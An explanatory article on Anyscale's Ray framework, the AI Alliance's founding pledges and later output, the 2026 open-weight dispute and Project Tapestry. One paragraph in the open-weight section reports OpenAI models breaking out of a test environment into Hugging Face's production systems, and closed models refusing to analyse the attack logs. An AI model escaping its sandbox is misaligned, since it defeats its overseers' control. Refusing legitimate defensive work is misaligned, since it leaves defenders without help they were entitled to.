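# Anyscale as a founding member of the AI Alliance

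## What is Anyscale, and what does "open AI" mean?

Anyscale is a software company that develops Ray, an open-source framework for spreading computing work over many machines. It was a founding member of the AI Alliance, the coalition for open AI that IBM and Meta launched on 5 December 2023. The launch announcement listed Anyscale among 57 organisations and included a statement of support from Robert Nishihara, then the company's chief executive. Anyscale's main contribution to open AI is software that other organisations use to train and run their models. It did not join as a developer of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

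### A business on top of free software

Ray began at the University of California, Berkeley, where Nishihara and Philipp Moritz were graduate students working on AI. In *Ray is Joining The PyTorch Foundation* (2025), Nishihara, Moritz and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, recall that the students needed to run their algorithms on clusters of processors, and that building the infrastructure took most of their time. They had a precedent in Apache Spark, a data-processing system built by earlier students in the same laboratory. In 2019 Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica founded Anyscale "to develop and commercialize Ray". The Chinese payments company Ant Group was Ray's first major production user, and Uber and Pinterest were among the next, but most companies had no AI work large enough to need a cluster until generative AI arrived.

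Anyscale's first commercial product came in September 2020. SiliconANGLE's *Anyscale's open-source Ray framework for distributed AI projects hits 1.0 release* (2020) reported that the company had begun beta testing a paid, managed version of Ray, while Ray itself stayed under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. That licence also lets competitors build commercial services on Ray, and several have. In a 2024 interview for The Stack's *Anyscale*, Nishihara named Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Databricks among the places where customers could already run Ray.

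Other companies in this position have tightened their licences to keep rivals out. Nishihara thought this was a weak defence. He argued that a company that only manages free software has too little to sell, so Anyscale had to offer better performance and reliability than the free version. He gave the example of customers who run jobs on thousands of Nvidia chips for four weeks at a time, for whom a crash on the fifth night is very expensive. By then Anyscale had raised $259 million, and Keerti Melkote, a former Hewlett Packard Enterprise executive, had just replaced him as chief executive.

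Anyscale's documentation describes the paid Anyscale Runtime as a "proprietary version of Ray" with the same programming interfaces, so customers can move their code back to the free version. The paid features include resuming a data job from a checkpoint after its whole cluster fails, and restarting a training run at the exact data sample where it stopped. Anyscale charges by use, either on machines it hosts or in the customer's own cloud or data centre. Its revenue therefore rises with the amount of computing customers do, whichever model they run. On its price list, an hour with an Nvidia H100 chip costs nearly 700 times as much as an hour on the cheapest machine without one.

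Ray has since moved to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. In July 2026, Anyscale announced an agreement to join the data-centre company Nscale.

### How Ray spreads work over machines

Suppose that a firm wants to summarise 1,000 documents and that each takes six seconds. One worker, meaning one running process, needs 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. Ten workers on ten machines take 100 documents each and finish in about 600 seconds, plus the cost of coordinating them. For N documents at t seconds each on W workers, the total time is roughly

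T ≈ (N × t) / W + c

where c stands for the time spent handing out work, moving data and collecting results. Adding workers shrinks only the first term. Beyond 1,000 workers it stops shrinking altogether, since no summary can take less than six seconds unless the programmer also splits the documents. Finer splitting has its own cost, because every extra piece adds to c, and Ray's *User Guides* list overly fine-grained tasks among the mistakes that harm speed.

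Without a framework, the firm's engineers would have to write the coordinating code themselves. Ray lets them mark an ordinary Python function, here the one that summarises a document, as "remote". Each call to it becomes a task that any free worker can run, and the call immediately returns a placeholder for the result, called a future. The program can therefore make all 1,000 calls without waiting and collect the summaries as they come in.

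Ray then has to decide where each task runs. In the original design, which Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues (2017) set out in *Ray*, a scheduler on each machine keeps new tasks there unless the machine is overloaded or lacks something the task needs, such as a graphics chip. Only then does the task go to a global scheduler, which estimates a waiting time for every suitable machine and picks the lowest:

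waiting time = (tasks in queue × average task time) + (size of data to fetch / network speed)

A machine that already holds the data but has five six-second tasks in its queue has an estimated wait of 30 seconds. An idle machine that must first fetch a gigabyte at 100 megabytes per second has an estimated wait of 10 seconds, so it gets the task. Making most scheduling decisions locally keeps the global scheduler from becoming a bottleneck.

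Data movement matters as much as queues. Each machine keeps task inputs and results in shared memory, where its tasks can read them without making copies, and Ray fetches only the missing data from other machines. When Moritz and colleagues placed tasks without considering where their inputs were stored, delays grew 10- to 100-fold for inputs of 10 to 100 megabytes.

Ray also handles machine failures. It records which task produced each result, and if a result is lost when a machine fails, it runs that task again on another machine. If one of the firm's ten machines fails after 300 seconds and its 50 finished summaries are lost, the other nine have 550 documents left to do, 61 or 62 each. The job then finishes after about 670 seconds instead of 600, without anyone having to restart it by hand.

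This protection has limits. According to Ray's *Object Fault Tolerance*, the system retries an ordinary task at most three times by default and assumes that a repeated task gives the same result, but a language model may write a different summary each time. Ray's *Node Fault Tolerance* says the entire cluster goes down if it loses its head node, the machine that holds its control data, unless the operator has prepared for this. Recovery is also harder for actors, Ray's term for workers that keep something in memory between calls, such as a large model that would take too long to reload for every document. By default, Ray does not retry their work.

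In the 2017 paper's tests, throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of machines, passing one million tasks per second on 60 machines and 1.8 million on 100. The tasks were empty, so the test measured how fast Ray could coordinate them. Moritz and colleagues cautioned that many realistic workloads would scale less well, because some steps must wait for others.

Ray's *Overview* lists five libraries built on this core: one each for loading data, training models, tuning their settings, serving them to users, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Reinforcement learning was Ray's first use and has become central again because developers now use it to build reasoning models. Anyscale's July 2026 announcement lists GLM, Nemotron, Composer and MAI among the model families that developers have built with Ray. All four belong to other companies.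 Anyscale has also sold access to models, but its Endpoints service hosted open models that others had made.

### Open code, open weights and fully open models

Ray is open-source software, which means that anyone may use, study, change and share its code under its licence. This is the oldest of the senses of "open" discussed here. A programmer who has the code of an ordinary program can see how it works and alter it. But an AI model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training produces. The code that runs the model doesn't contain those numbers or show how they were produced.

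A developer can open a model to different degrees. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can use, inspect and fine-tune (train further on new data), but without access to the full training code or data. A hospital could run such a model on its own computers and adapt it to its own records, but it could not find out what texts the model had learned from or repeat the training. To do either, it would need a fully open model, which is released with its weights, data and training code. Repeating the training would also take a great deal of computing power.

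The Open Source Initiative, a body that approves open-source licences, sets a standard between these two. Under version 1.0 of its definition, weights count as open source only if they come with the code that produced them and information about the data. InfoQ (2024) quotes Yann Dietrich, who reads the data clause as requiring enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system", but not the release of all the data. According to an accompanying explanation, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the requirement covers all data that the developer can legally share. A model trained partly on material that its developer may not redistribute can therefore still qualify, though it is not fully open. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* called the definition conservative, particularly because it sets no standard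 for how developers should share weights.

Everyday usage is looser than these definitions. The AI Alliance's launch announcement uses the term "open models" without specifying which parts a developer must release. Most of the political argument is about weights alone, because those are what a user needs to run a model outside its developer's control.

### The dispute over releasing weights

That argument flared up in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the trigger was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading American ones. Reports then emerged that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).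 By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI.

The signatories argue that open models widen access and increase competition. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for routine tasks, and competition extends from model developers to chips, cloud services and applications. Customers who hold the weights can keep their data in-house and avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories also argue that openness improves safety because more researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks, they add, need models as capable as the attackers'. Closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.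 The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions.

Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign. In a reply the company published three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. His objection concerns the most capable models. Developers can hardly monitor the use of released weights or keep guardrails on them, and they cannot recall downloaded copies if a model turns out to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Amodei also doubted that broad access favours defenders. He feared that in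 biology it favours attackers, who might weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to organise.

He proposed three measures instead of a ban: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation (the use of one model's outputs to train another), and requiring safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He said his greatest fear, an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI, has little to do with openness, because such a state could train its most dangerous model in secret.

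The two positions are closer than the public quarrel suggested, and they differ mainly over who carries the burden of proof. The signatories want evidence of harm before models are restricted, while Amodei wants evidence of safety before they are released. The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks, because users can install a repair when someone finds a flaw in a program, but someone who wants to misuse a model will keep the old weights. That favours testing the most capable models before release. But Amodei admits that testing would have to be global, including China, to work. Until it is, a rule in one country would mainly bind developers there. Mishcon de Reya found the concerns about cybersecurity credible but doubted that restricting access would stop sophisticated actors.

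Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that in the same month, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs on security grounds, so Hugging Face turned to open models that it could run itself. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need open weights, but it isn't evidence about biology, which worries Amodei most.

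Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) charged that the company wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. The charge is somewhat persuasive on distillation, which Amodei himself says brings Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. It is less persuasive on testing, because he would exempt less capable models entirely.

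Both sides have commercial interests. Axios observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position, since sellers of chips and infrastructure gain from every additional model, though Google and OpenAI signed the letter while selling mostly closed models. Anyscale makes its money from computing, so a larger supply of downloadable models should suit it. This is an inference from Anyscale's prices, since the company had not signed the letter as of 3 August.

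## What did the founding members pledge in December 2023?

The AI Alliance's launch announcement of December 2023, an earlier statement in favour of open AI, listed Anyscale as a founding member. The founding members backed six broad objectives and the outline of an organisation to pursue them, but the announcement gave no member a specific duty.

### The six objectives

The first item on the AI Alliance's list is safety, which covers benchmarks (fixed tests for comparing systems), evaluation standards and a catalogue of "vetted safety, security and trust tools". To vet a filter meant to stop a chatbot from giving out personal data, for example, members would have to agree on test prompts, measure how often the filter fails and how often it blocks harmless answers, and repeat the test as new models appear. Andy Thurai, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance*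 (2023), doubted that there was a gap to fill, since developers could already use MLPerf to measure performance and Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360 to check for bias. But having many tools is also a reason for a catalogue, because developers still need to know which ones work.

The next objective is to advance the "ecosystem" of open foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. A member can do this without releasing a model. The founders wanted models for many languages, for several kinds of data such as text and images, and for science, with climate and education as sample uses. Varsha Apte of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay hoped to help create speech and language models for more languages, accents and dialects. That would require recordings from many speakers, people to transcribe them and a lot of computing time. In *IBM, Meta, and more than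 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023), Darío Gil, IBM's head of research, pointed to an open model that IBM and NASA had already built on geospatial data, which he said could track deforestation or predict crop yields.

For their hardware objective, the founders wanted more people to write and adopt the software that makes AI accelerators usable. These chips are designed for the heavy arithmetic of training and running models. A model tuned to Nvidia's chips may run slowly on AMD's, or not at all, until engineers write and test new versions of the underlying routines. If they do this in shared open code, other groups don't have to repeat the work.

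To build skills and support exploratory research, the founders wanted students and academics to learn from AI projects and contribute to them. A university could, for instance, give students credit for improving an open evaluation tool, but it would need teachers, computing time and experienced engineers willing to review beginners' code. Gil told Weiss that IBM had committed about $100 million to university AI research over five years, but this was IBM's own programme, not an Alliance budget.

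The objective of informing the public and policymakers includes a political position. The material is to cover benefits, risks, solutions and "precision regulation". The last is IBM's own term, which IBM (2023) had used in a call for targeted policies that would give companies more responsibility for trustworthy AI. Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab wrote in a launch-day post, quoted in Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems*, that under this approach governments should regulate the uses of AI, whether the model is open or closed, and should not require licences to develop it. A briefing based on this approach might recommend strict rules for software that screens job applicants but none for the general model it runs on. The timing mattered because European Union negotiators were due to meet the next day and, as O'Brien reported in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (2023),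 were still debating an exemption for some open-source AI components.

The last objective, and the easiest to meet, is to start initiatives that encourage safe open development and hold events that show how members use open technology. A workshop at which a hospital explains how it adapted an open model to its records would count.

### The planned organisation

Members were to form working groups in all these areas. A governing board and a technical oversight committee would advance the projects and set common standards and guidelines. The announcement leaves out who would sit on either body, who would choose its members and whether it could reject a project. Neither body existed at launch, according to Axios' *Open source AI fights back* (2023). Gil told Weiss that the founders were still working out the governance, which might lead to an external non-profit.

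In *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice-president for AI research, told Lazzaro (2023) that members would start projects and run them autonomously, and that others could join as they saw fit. Open-source software often grows this way. The arrangement suits a coalition whose members want different things, but it leaves an objective unpursued if no member volunteers to work on it.

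Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, said in TechTarget's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance to promote open AI* that the safety and trust group was already meeting, and that a policy and advocacy group and a steering committee would follow. Mark Beccue, an analyst at Futurum Group, told TechTarget that working groups were a good way to get something done, but Futurum Group warned in its own commentary that agreement on standards could take years.

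### How binding was the text?

The Alliance introduces its objectives by saying it "plans to start or enhance projects" that meet them, which commits it to very little. Plans can change, and "enhance" allows members to count work they were already doing. MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, could go on improving its benchmarks as before, and the Alliance could call that progress on its first objective. The founders committed more firmly to a structure than to results, saying that the Alliance "will" establish its board and committee.

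The announcement sets no deadline, budget or measure of success. It does not require members to supply staff, money, code or computing time, or to release their work under a particular licence. It also has no procedure for dealing with a member that does nothing. Under the AI Alliance's later membership terms, however, members of its non-profit community should contribute to at least one working group or project.

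Some members offered more than the common text required. Sethuraman Panchanathan, director of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), said that researchers would get the Alliance's tools through a pilot programme for sharing AI resources. Red Hat offered members the use of two of its software platforms, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM, Meta and others team up with academia and advocacy groups* (2023). These are the most concrete offers from launch day, though the NSF's depended on the Alliance producing something to share. The research capacity worth tens of billions of dollars that Raghavan mentioned was the members' combined total, and none of them had pledged it to the Alliance.

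The most serious gap in the pledges is that they do not define "open". Raghavan told Lazzaro that the Alliance had no position on the definition yet and that a working group would develop one, perhaps as a framework with several levels of openness. The announcement counts Meta's Llama 2 among the members' open models, but *Champion for Openness* classed it as only semi-open because widely used applications need a special licence from Meta. Lazzaro cited researchers who had called Meta's description of the model as open source "borderline dishonest", and suspected that Meta wanted to change the ideals of open source instead of meeting them. A scale of openness could be useful, but without a minimum, almost any release would qualify, and outsiders could not tell whether a member had broken its pledge.

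The pledge's vagueness probably helped the coalition grow. NASA, a Japanese university and Meta could all endorse open innovation in general, while a shared budget or a compulsory licence would have meant long negotiations and fewer members.

### Who joined, and what they could gain

Of the 57 listed organisations, which include IBM and Meta, fewer than half are companies.

| Type | Number | Examples |
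|---|---|---|
| Companies | 25 | AMD, Anyscale, Hugging Face, Oracle, Sony |
| Universities and academic institutes | 19 | UC Berkeley, ETH Zurich, University of Tokyo |
| Non-profits and consortia | 6 | Linux Foundation, MLCommons, Partnership on AI |
| Public science bodies | 5 | CERN, NASA, NSF |
| Hospital group | 1 | Cleveland Clinic |
| AI research and teaching group | 1 | Fast.ai |

The number of independent voices is slightly smaller. Red Hat belongs to IBM, and Travis Oliphant was chief executive of both Quansight and OpenTeams.

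Chip makers such as AMD, Intel and Cerebras had a clear interest in open AI software. Nvidia dominated the market for AI chips, and customers will not switch to a rival whose chips their software cannot use. Every popular open model or tool that runs well on AMD's chips gives AMD more potential buyers, and outside contributors bear part of the software's cost. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, praised open standards and development that draws on the whole industry.

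University researchers have other needs, namely models whose workings they can examine, affordable computing power and a way to get their research to users. The Mass Open Cloud Alliance, a research cloud run by Boston University and Harvard, hoped to supply members with cheap computing. Jeffrey Rhoads of the University of Notre Dame looked forward to working with companies that bring new technology to the public. Joining cost little, and it gave academics a say in projects that large companies might otherwise have shaped alone.

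Software firms sell products that work with models. LlamaIndex, for example, helps developers connect language models to private data, so its product is more useful when there are more models to choose from. Its co-founder, Jerry Liu, gave roughly this reason for supporting open models. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, told TechTarget that it wanted to offer customers a choice of models. Anyscale belongs in this group because developers can use Ray, one of the members' frameworks named in the announcement, with many different models.

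The members' interests only partly overlap. AMD, Intel and Cerebras compete with one another, and a hospital group has little stake in accelerator software. The loose project structure allowed for these differences but also made the members less likely to act as a bloc.

### A challenge to closed developers

Much of the coverage focused on the absence of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Nvidia. Weiss saw the launch as an apparent attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Gil complained to him that the past year's conversation about AI had centred on a very small number of institutions, but replied only "You know who" when asked which ones.

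An earlier draft of the announcement, which Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch received as a press release the week before, was blunter. It contrasted the Alliance with a small number of companies that had a "closed, proprietary vision for the AI industry", according to his article, which the blogger JL (2023) reposted in *IBM and Meta Form 50 Corp AI Alliance, But To What End*. The published announcement lacks that sentence, but Gil (2023) used the phrase the same day in *The future of AI is too important*, an essay that described AI as approaching a fork in the road between control by a few companies and a path open to the many.

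Commercial rivalry explains the membership at least as well as a disagreement about openness does. *Champion for Openness* noted that the developers of GPT Neo and Mistral were absent, although they had released models under more permissive licences than Llama 2's. Nvidia was absent too, although it maintained many open models, and Wiggers wondered whether it preferred not to collaborate with Intel and AMD. IT World Canada's *New AI Alliance to advance open source AI convenes IBM, Meta, AMD* observed that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, did join, even though Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among its founders.

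Several commentators doubted that the Alliance would achieve much. Wiggers found no deadlines or concrete objectives, and asked how its work would differ from that of the Partnership on AI. Thurai told SiliconANGLE that it looked like "more of an attention-seeking headline than anything concrete". The text does lack deadlines and duties, but its objectives are more concrete than Thurai suggested. For example, it will be possible to check after a few years whether a catalogue of vetted tools exists. *Champion for Openness* is more hopeful and describes the Alliance as a possible counterweight to well-financed companies that open development threatens.

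Others questioned the founders' motives. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington told TechTarget that, in what he called the cynical view, Meta had missed its chance to lead in AI and was getting others to sign up with it. Thurai thought IBM might benefit a lot if members used its chips, cloud and software, but was sceptical about the value for everyone else. In Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*, Wai Chee Dimock welcomed the range of institutions but disputed Meta and IBM's claim to the moral high ground. She noted that within a day of the launch, Meta announced an image generator trained on 1.1 billion Facebook and Instagram photos.

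The founders answered that openness makes AI safer. Gil wrote that governance and safety could improve "only" through an open community that exchanges ideas and shares decisions. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, questioned the other side's motives, telling O'Brien that raising fears about open-source innovation was a classic way for established companies to capture regulation. Critics of open release also raised concerns unrelated to profit. David Evan Harris of UC Berkeley warned of disinformation in elections, and Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology called it irresponsible to release open models without guardrails.

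Gil's "only" goes too far, because a closed developer can also test its models and bring in outside experts. *Champion for Openness* summarised the weaker claim that open-source advocates generally make, that anyone can spot dangers in a transparent model. That is plausible, and shared benchmarks and vetted tools would help people look for them. But finding a fault does not stop someone from misusing a model. At launch the Alliance had no safeguard of its own against misuse and, according to Axios, relied on guidance from the Partnership on AI.

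Meta described the project much more mildly than Gil did. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, said in the announcement that AI is better when developers build it openly, but that the Alliance's tools and knowledge would help "whether models are shared openly or not". He told Axios that Meta's priority was more open research collaboration, whether or not this led to more open models. This is sensible for safety work, since a good test for dangerous behaviour is as useful on a closed model as on an open one. But Meta, one of the two companies leading a coalition for open AI, had also described the coalition's purpose in terms that a developer of closed models could accept.

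## What has the AI Alliance done about its pledges?

The AI Alliance has produced something under each of its six objectives, though much of it is guides, catalogues and tests that bring together members' existing work. Its most ambitious project, Tapestry, aims to train a common AI model across many countries, but it began only in 2026 and has so far yielded small experiments. The coalition has grown from 57 listed organisations to more than 200 and has set up a trade association to defend open models. IBM still provides the Alliance's chairman. Meta has released a closed model, and no Meta representative appears on the Alliance's boards.

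### From two working groups to two non-profits

In early 2024 the AI Alliance announced more than 20 new members and its first two working groups. The safety and trust tooling group was to publish guidance, improve tests for sensitive data and cybersecurity threats, and establish a "definitive set" of benchmarking capabilities. The policy advocacy group was to bring engineers and policymakers together and speak for people who rely on open source.

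By December 2024 the AI Alliance had more than 140 member organisations in 23 countries and 12 major working groups with more than 1,200 participants, according to its first-year review, *Our First Year*. The review also lists 93 active projects, including "affiliated" projects that members had developed themselves. In it, the Alliance promised to increase its "reach and impact" tenfold in 2025 but did not say how it would measure either. Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, an invitation to a 2026 briefing, gives 205 organisations, an increase of less than half, along with 29 countries and more than 30 open projects.

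The AI Alliance took 18 months to set up the governing board that its founders had promised at launch. On 20 June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two linked non-profits, each with its own board. One is a research and education body under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, the category for charities, and the other is a trade association under section 501(c)(6). A steering committee drawn from 20 members oversees the projects, roughly the role the founders had planned for a technical oversight committee. The announcement called the research body a "registered 501(c)(3)", but a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page, which carries posts up to November 2026, says that the tax authorities have yet to approve its application.

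### Results under the six objectives

| Objective | Main output | Who led it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Guide to safety tools; evaluation software | IBM Research and Alliance staff maintain the evaluation work |
| Open models | SemiKong, a model for the chip industry; a data catalogue | Aitomatic led SemiKong |
| Hardware | Guide to accelerator software | No leader named |
| Skills and research | Guide to AI competencies | Skills working group, with the Aspen Institute |
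| Informing the public and policymakers | Four policy documents in 2024 | No authors named |
| Initiatives and events | Thirty events in 2024 | The Alliance and other organisers |

The Alliance has published the catalogue of safety tools that its founders promised, as a "living guide" that it keeps adding to. The guide includes Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and MLCommons' AILuminate, along with a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. These organisations built the tools, and the Alliance collected them in one place. The founders had promised "vetted" tools, but the Alliance describes the guide without mentioning any test that a tool must pass to be listed.

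More of the later evaluation work is original. In December 2024 the Alliance released the beginnings of a taxonomy of what developers should test, an early software platform for running the tests, and a dashboard called Safety BAT. The dashboard compares benchmarks so that users can choose a set that tests as much as possible with the least duplication. A team building a healthcare chatbot, for example, needs both general safety tests and medical ones. The dashboard is a sensible answer to the complaint at launch that the field already had enough tools. The working group had more than 230 participants, but the Alliance names only two maintainers for the initiative, Jonathan Bnayahu of IBM Research and Dean Wampler of the Alliance itself.

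SemiKong was the Alliance's first open model for a single industry. Aitomatic, a Californian industrial AI company, led its development, and members trained it on expert data about semiconductor processing. The AI Alliance's *Our Work* describes it as fully open. Other members have worked on GEO-Bench, which tests models that analyse observations of the Earth.

The Alliance has also worked on training data through its Open Trusted Data Initiative, which began in December 2024 with more than 150 participants, a first catalogue of datasets and a draft standard for recording where data came from. A dataset counts as "trusted" if its origin and handling are clear, so its contents may still be inaccurate. The organisers hoped to cover most of the world's languages, and the Alliance now also offers SYNTH, a multilingual collection of synthetic text.

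The Alliance has produced the least for its hardware objective. The founders wanted shared software that would make more AI chips usable, but the main output is a guide to existing software. The guide explains how common accelerators connect to tools such as PyTorch, which should help developers switch chips. However, *Our Work* lists no accelerator software among the Alliance's own projects.

A working group of more than 150 people prepared a guide to the AI knowledge and skills that students and workers need, with a framework for designing courses around them. The guide alone is not evidence that any university has changed its teaching. IBM, Red Hat, the Mass Open Cloud and the National Science Foundation began work with the Alliance on a shared cloud for academic researchers. The Alliance later blogged about a partnership with the National AI Research Resource Pilot, apparently the programme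 through which the foundation's director had offered to distribute the Alliance's tools.

Events were the easiest objective for the Alliance to meet. In 2024 it led or took part in 30 of them, with more than 20,000 participants in 10 countries.

*Open Trusted Data Initiative (OTDI) Overview* (Wampler, 2025) still listed six focus areas that closely followed the original objectives, with applications and tools in place of events. *Our Work* now lists only three: data and models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence), and safety and governance. Hardware and education now appear as individual guides under these headings. The framework for degrees of openness that an IBM executive suggested at launch is not on the list.

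### Policy submissions and a lobby for open models

The Alliance's first-year review lists four policy documents from 2024. Two responded to consultations by US agencies, one by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights, and one by NIST on managing the misuse of powerful models. The third was a statement against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, and the fourth responded to a Japanese competition authority's paper on generative AI.

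The review argues that laws written for large proprietary models should treat open ones explicitly, because the two differ in their benefits, incentives and ways of managing risk. It also argues that legislators need to understand how developers build AI, particularly in the open, and that laws should not make the developer of a foundation model unduly responsible for what others build with it, because the actual risk depends on the application.

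The last argument follows IBM's "precision regulation". It works well for a hospital or an employer, which a regulator can identify and inspect, but less well for someone who downloads a model to prepare a cyberattack and doesn't intend to obey rules about its use. In that case, the developer may be the only party who can test for the danger beforehand.

The Alliance's specific requests are harder to establish. *Responding to the U.S. NTIA request for comment* explains what the agency wanted to know but not what the Alliance recommended. The review says each document represents "a broad consensus of leaders" in the member organisations, but it names no signatories. Membership alone therefore does not show that a particular organisation opposed SB 1047, for example.

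The trade association has made this policy work more openly political. On its membership page, the AI Alliance warns that "regulation could significantly block open source AI models", calls the other side well organised and well funded, and says that it intends to meet the threat. There are four levels of paid membership:

| Level | What members get |
|---|---|
| Platinum | Seat on the policy steering committee, support for several projects, leadership of working groups, top sponsorship billing |
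| Gold | Vote for the policy committee, support for one project, leadership of working groups, sponsorship of all events |
| Silver | Basic benefits, for companies with more than 100 people |
| Start-up and small business | The same basic benefits, also open to non-profits aligned with industry |

The basic membership benefits are participation in working groups, publicity, publishing and attendance at events. In 2026 and 2027, dues pay for a media and sign-on campaign, explanatory publications, briefings for Congress, the administration and federal agencies, and a proposed policy framework for AI. The Association is modeling the framework on the "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce" from the early days of the internet. Some of the dues may fund lobbying, since the Association warns members that they cannot deduct that share as a business expense. According to a summary of a July 2026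 webinar by the AI Alliance, the Association can also raise money for open-source projects and non-profit AI initiatives.

Selling influence over policy is normal for a trade association, but it fits poorly with a coalition that began by objecting to a few companies controlling AI. A large company can buy a seat on the policy committee, while a small firm at the lowest membership level has neither a seat nor a vote. The separate charitable body reduces the problem for universities, which can work on projects without joining the Association, but policymakers may still assume that universities share the Association's views.

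### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry, the Alliance's largest project, addresses a weakness of open weights, which is that most users can adapt a finished model but have no say in how its developer makes it. The AI Alliance (2026) launched the project on 8 April 2026 and named Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, as its chief science adviser. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports LeCun's argument at a United Nations event that most countries cannot afford to build their own large language models but could contribute to a shared one.

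The plan works in repeated rounds. Every partner receives a copy of the same base model and trains it further on its own machines, using data that it may be unwilling or legally unable to hand over. It then sends back the changes in the model's weights, while the data stays where it is. A central team checks and combines the changes and sends out an improved base model for the next round. In the simplest method of combining them,

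new weight = old weight + average of the partners' changes

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and training moves it to 0.56 in India and 0.52 in Australia. The changes are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04, so the new shared value is 0.54. The same calculation applies to every other weight in the model.

A partner can also adapt the base model to its own language, laws or industry at any point. The partner controls the resulting version, which the Alliance calls a "sovereign derivative", and does not have to share it. For example, a ministry could contribute what a model learns from public archives and keep private another version trained on confidential records.

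According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), Wampler told some 30 researchers and partners in Paris that, besides averaging, the system needs human review, a history of every contribution and a way to undo a single one. If a partner's data proved faulty, the central team could then withdraw that partner's changes, though later rounds might already have built on them. Christopher Nguyen, Aitomatic's chief executive and Tapestry's chief architect, wants the design to prevent "capture", so that no organisation can take the shared model away when its strategy changes.

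Keeping data local doesn't guarantee that it stays secret, because changes in a model's weights can reveal something about the data that produced them. According to the technical website for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, one of the project's provisional work groups is assigned to study such leaks. The plan is also to start from an existing open-weight model, so the first partners would inherit another developer's choices about data and design.

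The first results came on 1 September 2026. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports two proofs of concept across India, Australia and the United States. The participants included BharatGen, an Indian public AI programme, and Monash University. Four sites exchanged weights without moving any training data, and local training continued when another site dropped out.

In the same tests, the result was about a third worse when the sites merged their weights half as often, with the same total amount of training. But frequent merging requires more communication between distant data centres. The Indian site also had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished first and took in only a couple of its updates. Tapestry is meant to help partners with weak hardware, among others, but these partners could end up contributing little to the shared model.

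Cultural adaptation gave the most disappointing result. Further training on culturally specific data changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. A model might, for example, endorse deference to elders in a questionnaire and still give the same family advice as before. In June the AI Alliance had reported progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture, but the later finding raises the question of how that progress was measured.

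The Alliance deserves credit for publishing these failures, but they undercut its statement that "the science is ready" and only coordination remains. Merging across unequal sites and changing a model's cultural behaviour are unsolved research problems, and the experiments did not test whether a consortium can match the best models.

Beyond BharatGen and Monash, the consortium includes Aitomatic, Stony Brook University and Flower Labs. OpenMined, Common Crawl and the mobile industry body GSMA were due to join for the next stage, scheduled for September to November 2026, which was to connect more sites and work on the cultural problem. The next steps on the roadmap are a small base model by the end of 2026, early uses in government and industry in the first half of 2027, and an attempt at frontier scale from that summer. The last step depends on computing power, data and money that the Alliance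 has yet to secure. The targets for its wider 2026 campaign, which covers both non-profits, are more than $100 million and 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing (the work of 10,000 graphics chips for a year).

### The founders move apart

Meta released its first closed model, Muse Spark, on the day the Alliance launched Tapestry. The model came without weights, an architecture paper or a public account of its methods, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Meta had been the company most closely identified with open weights since Llama 2.

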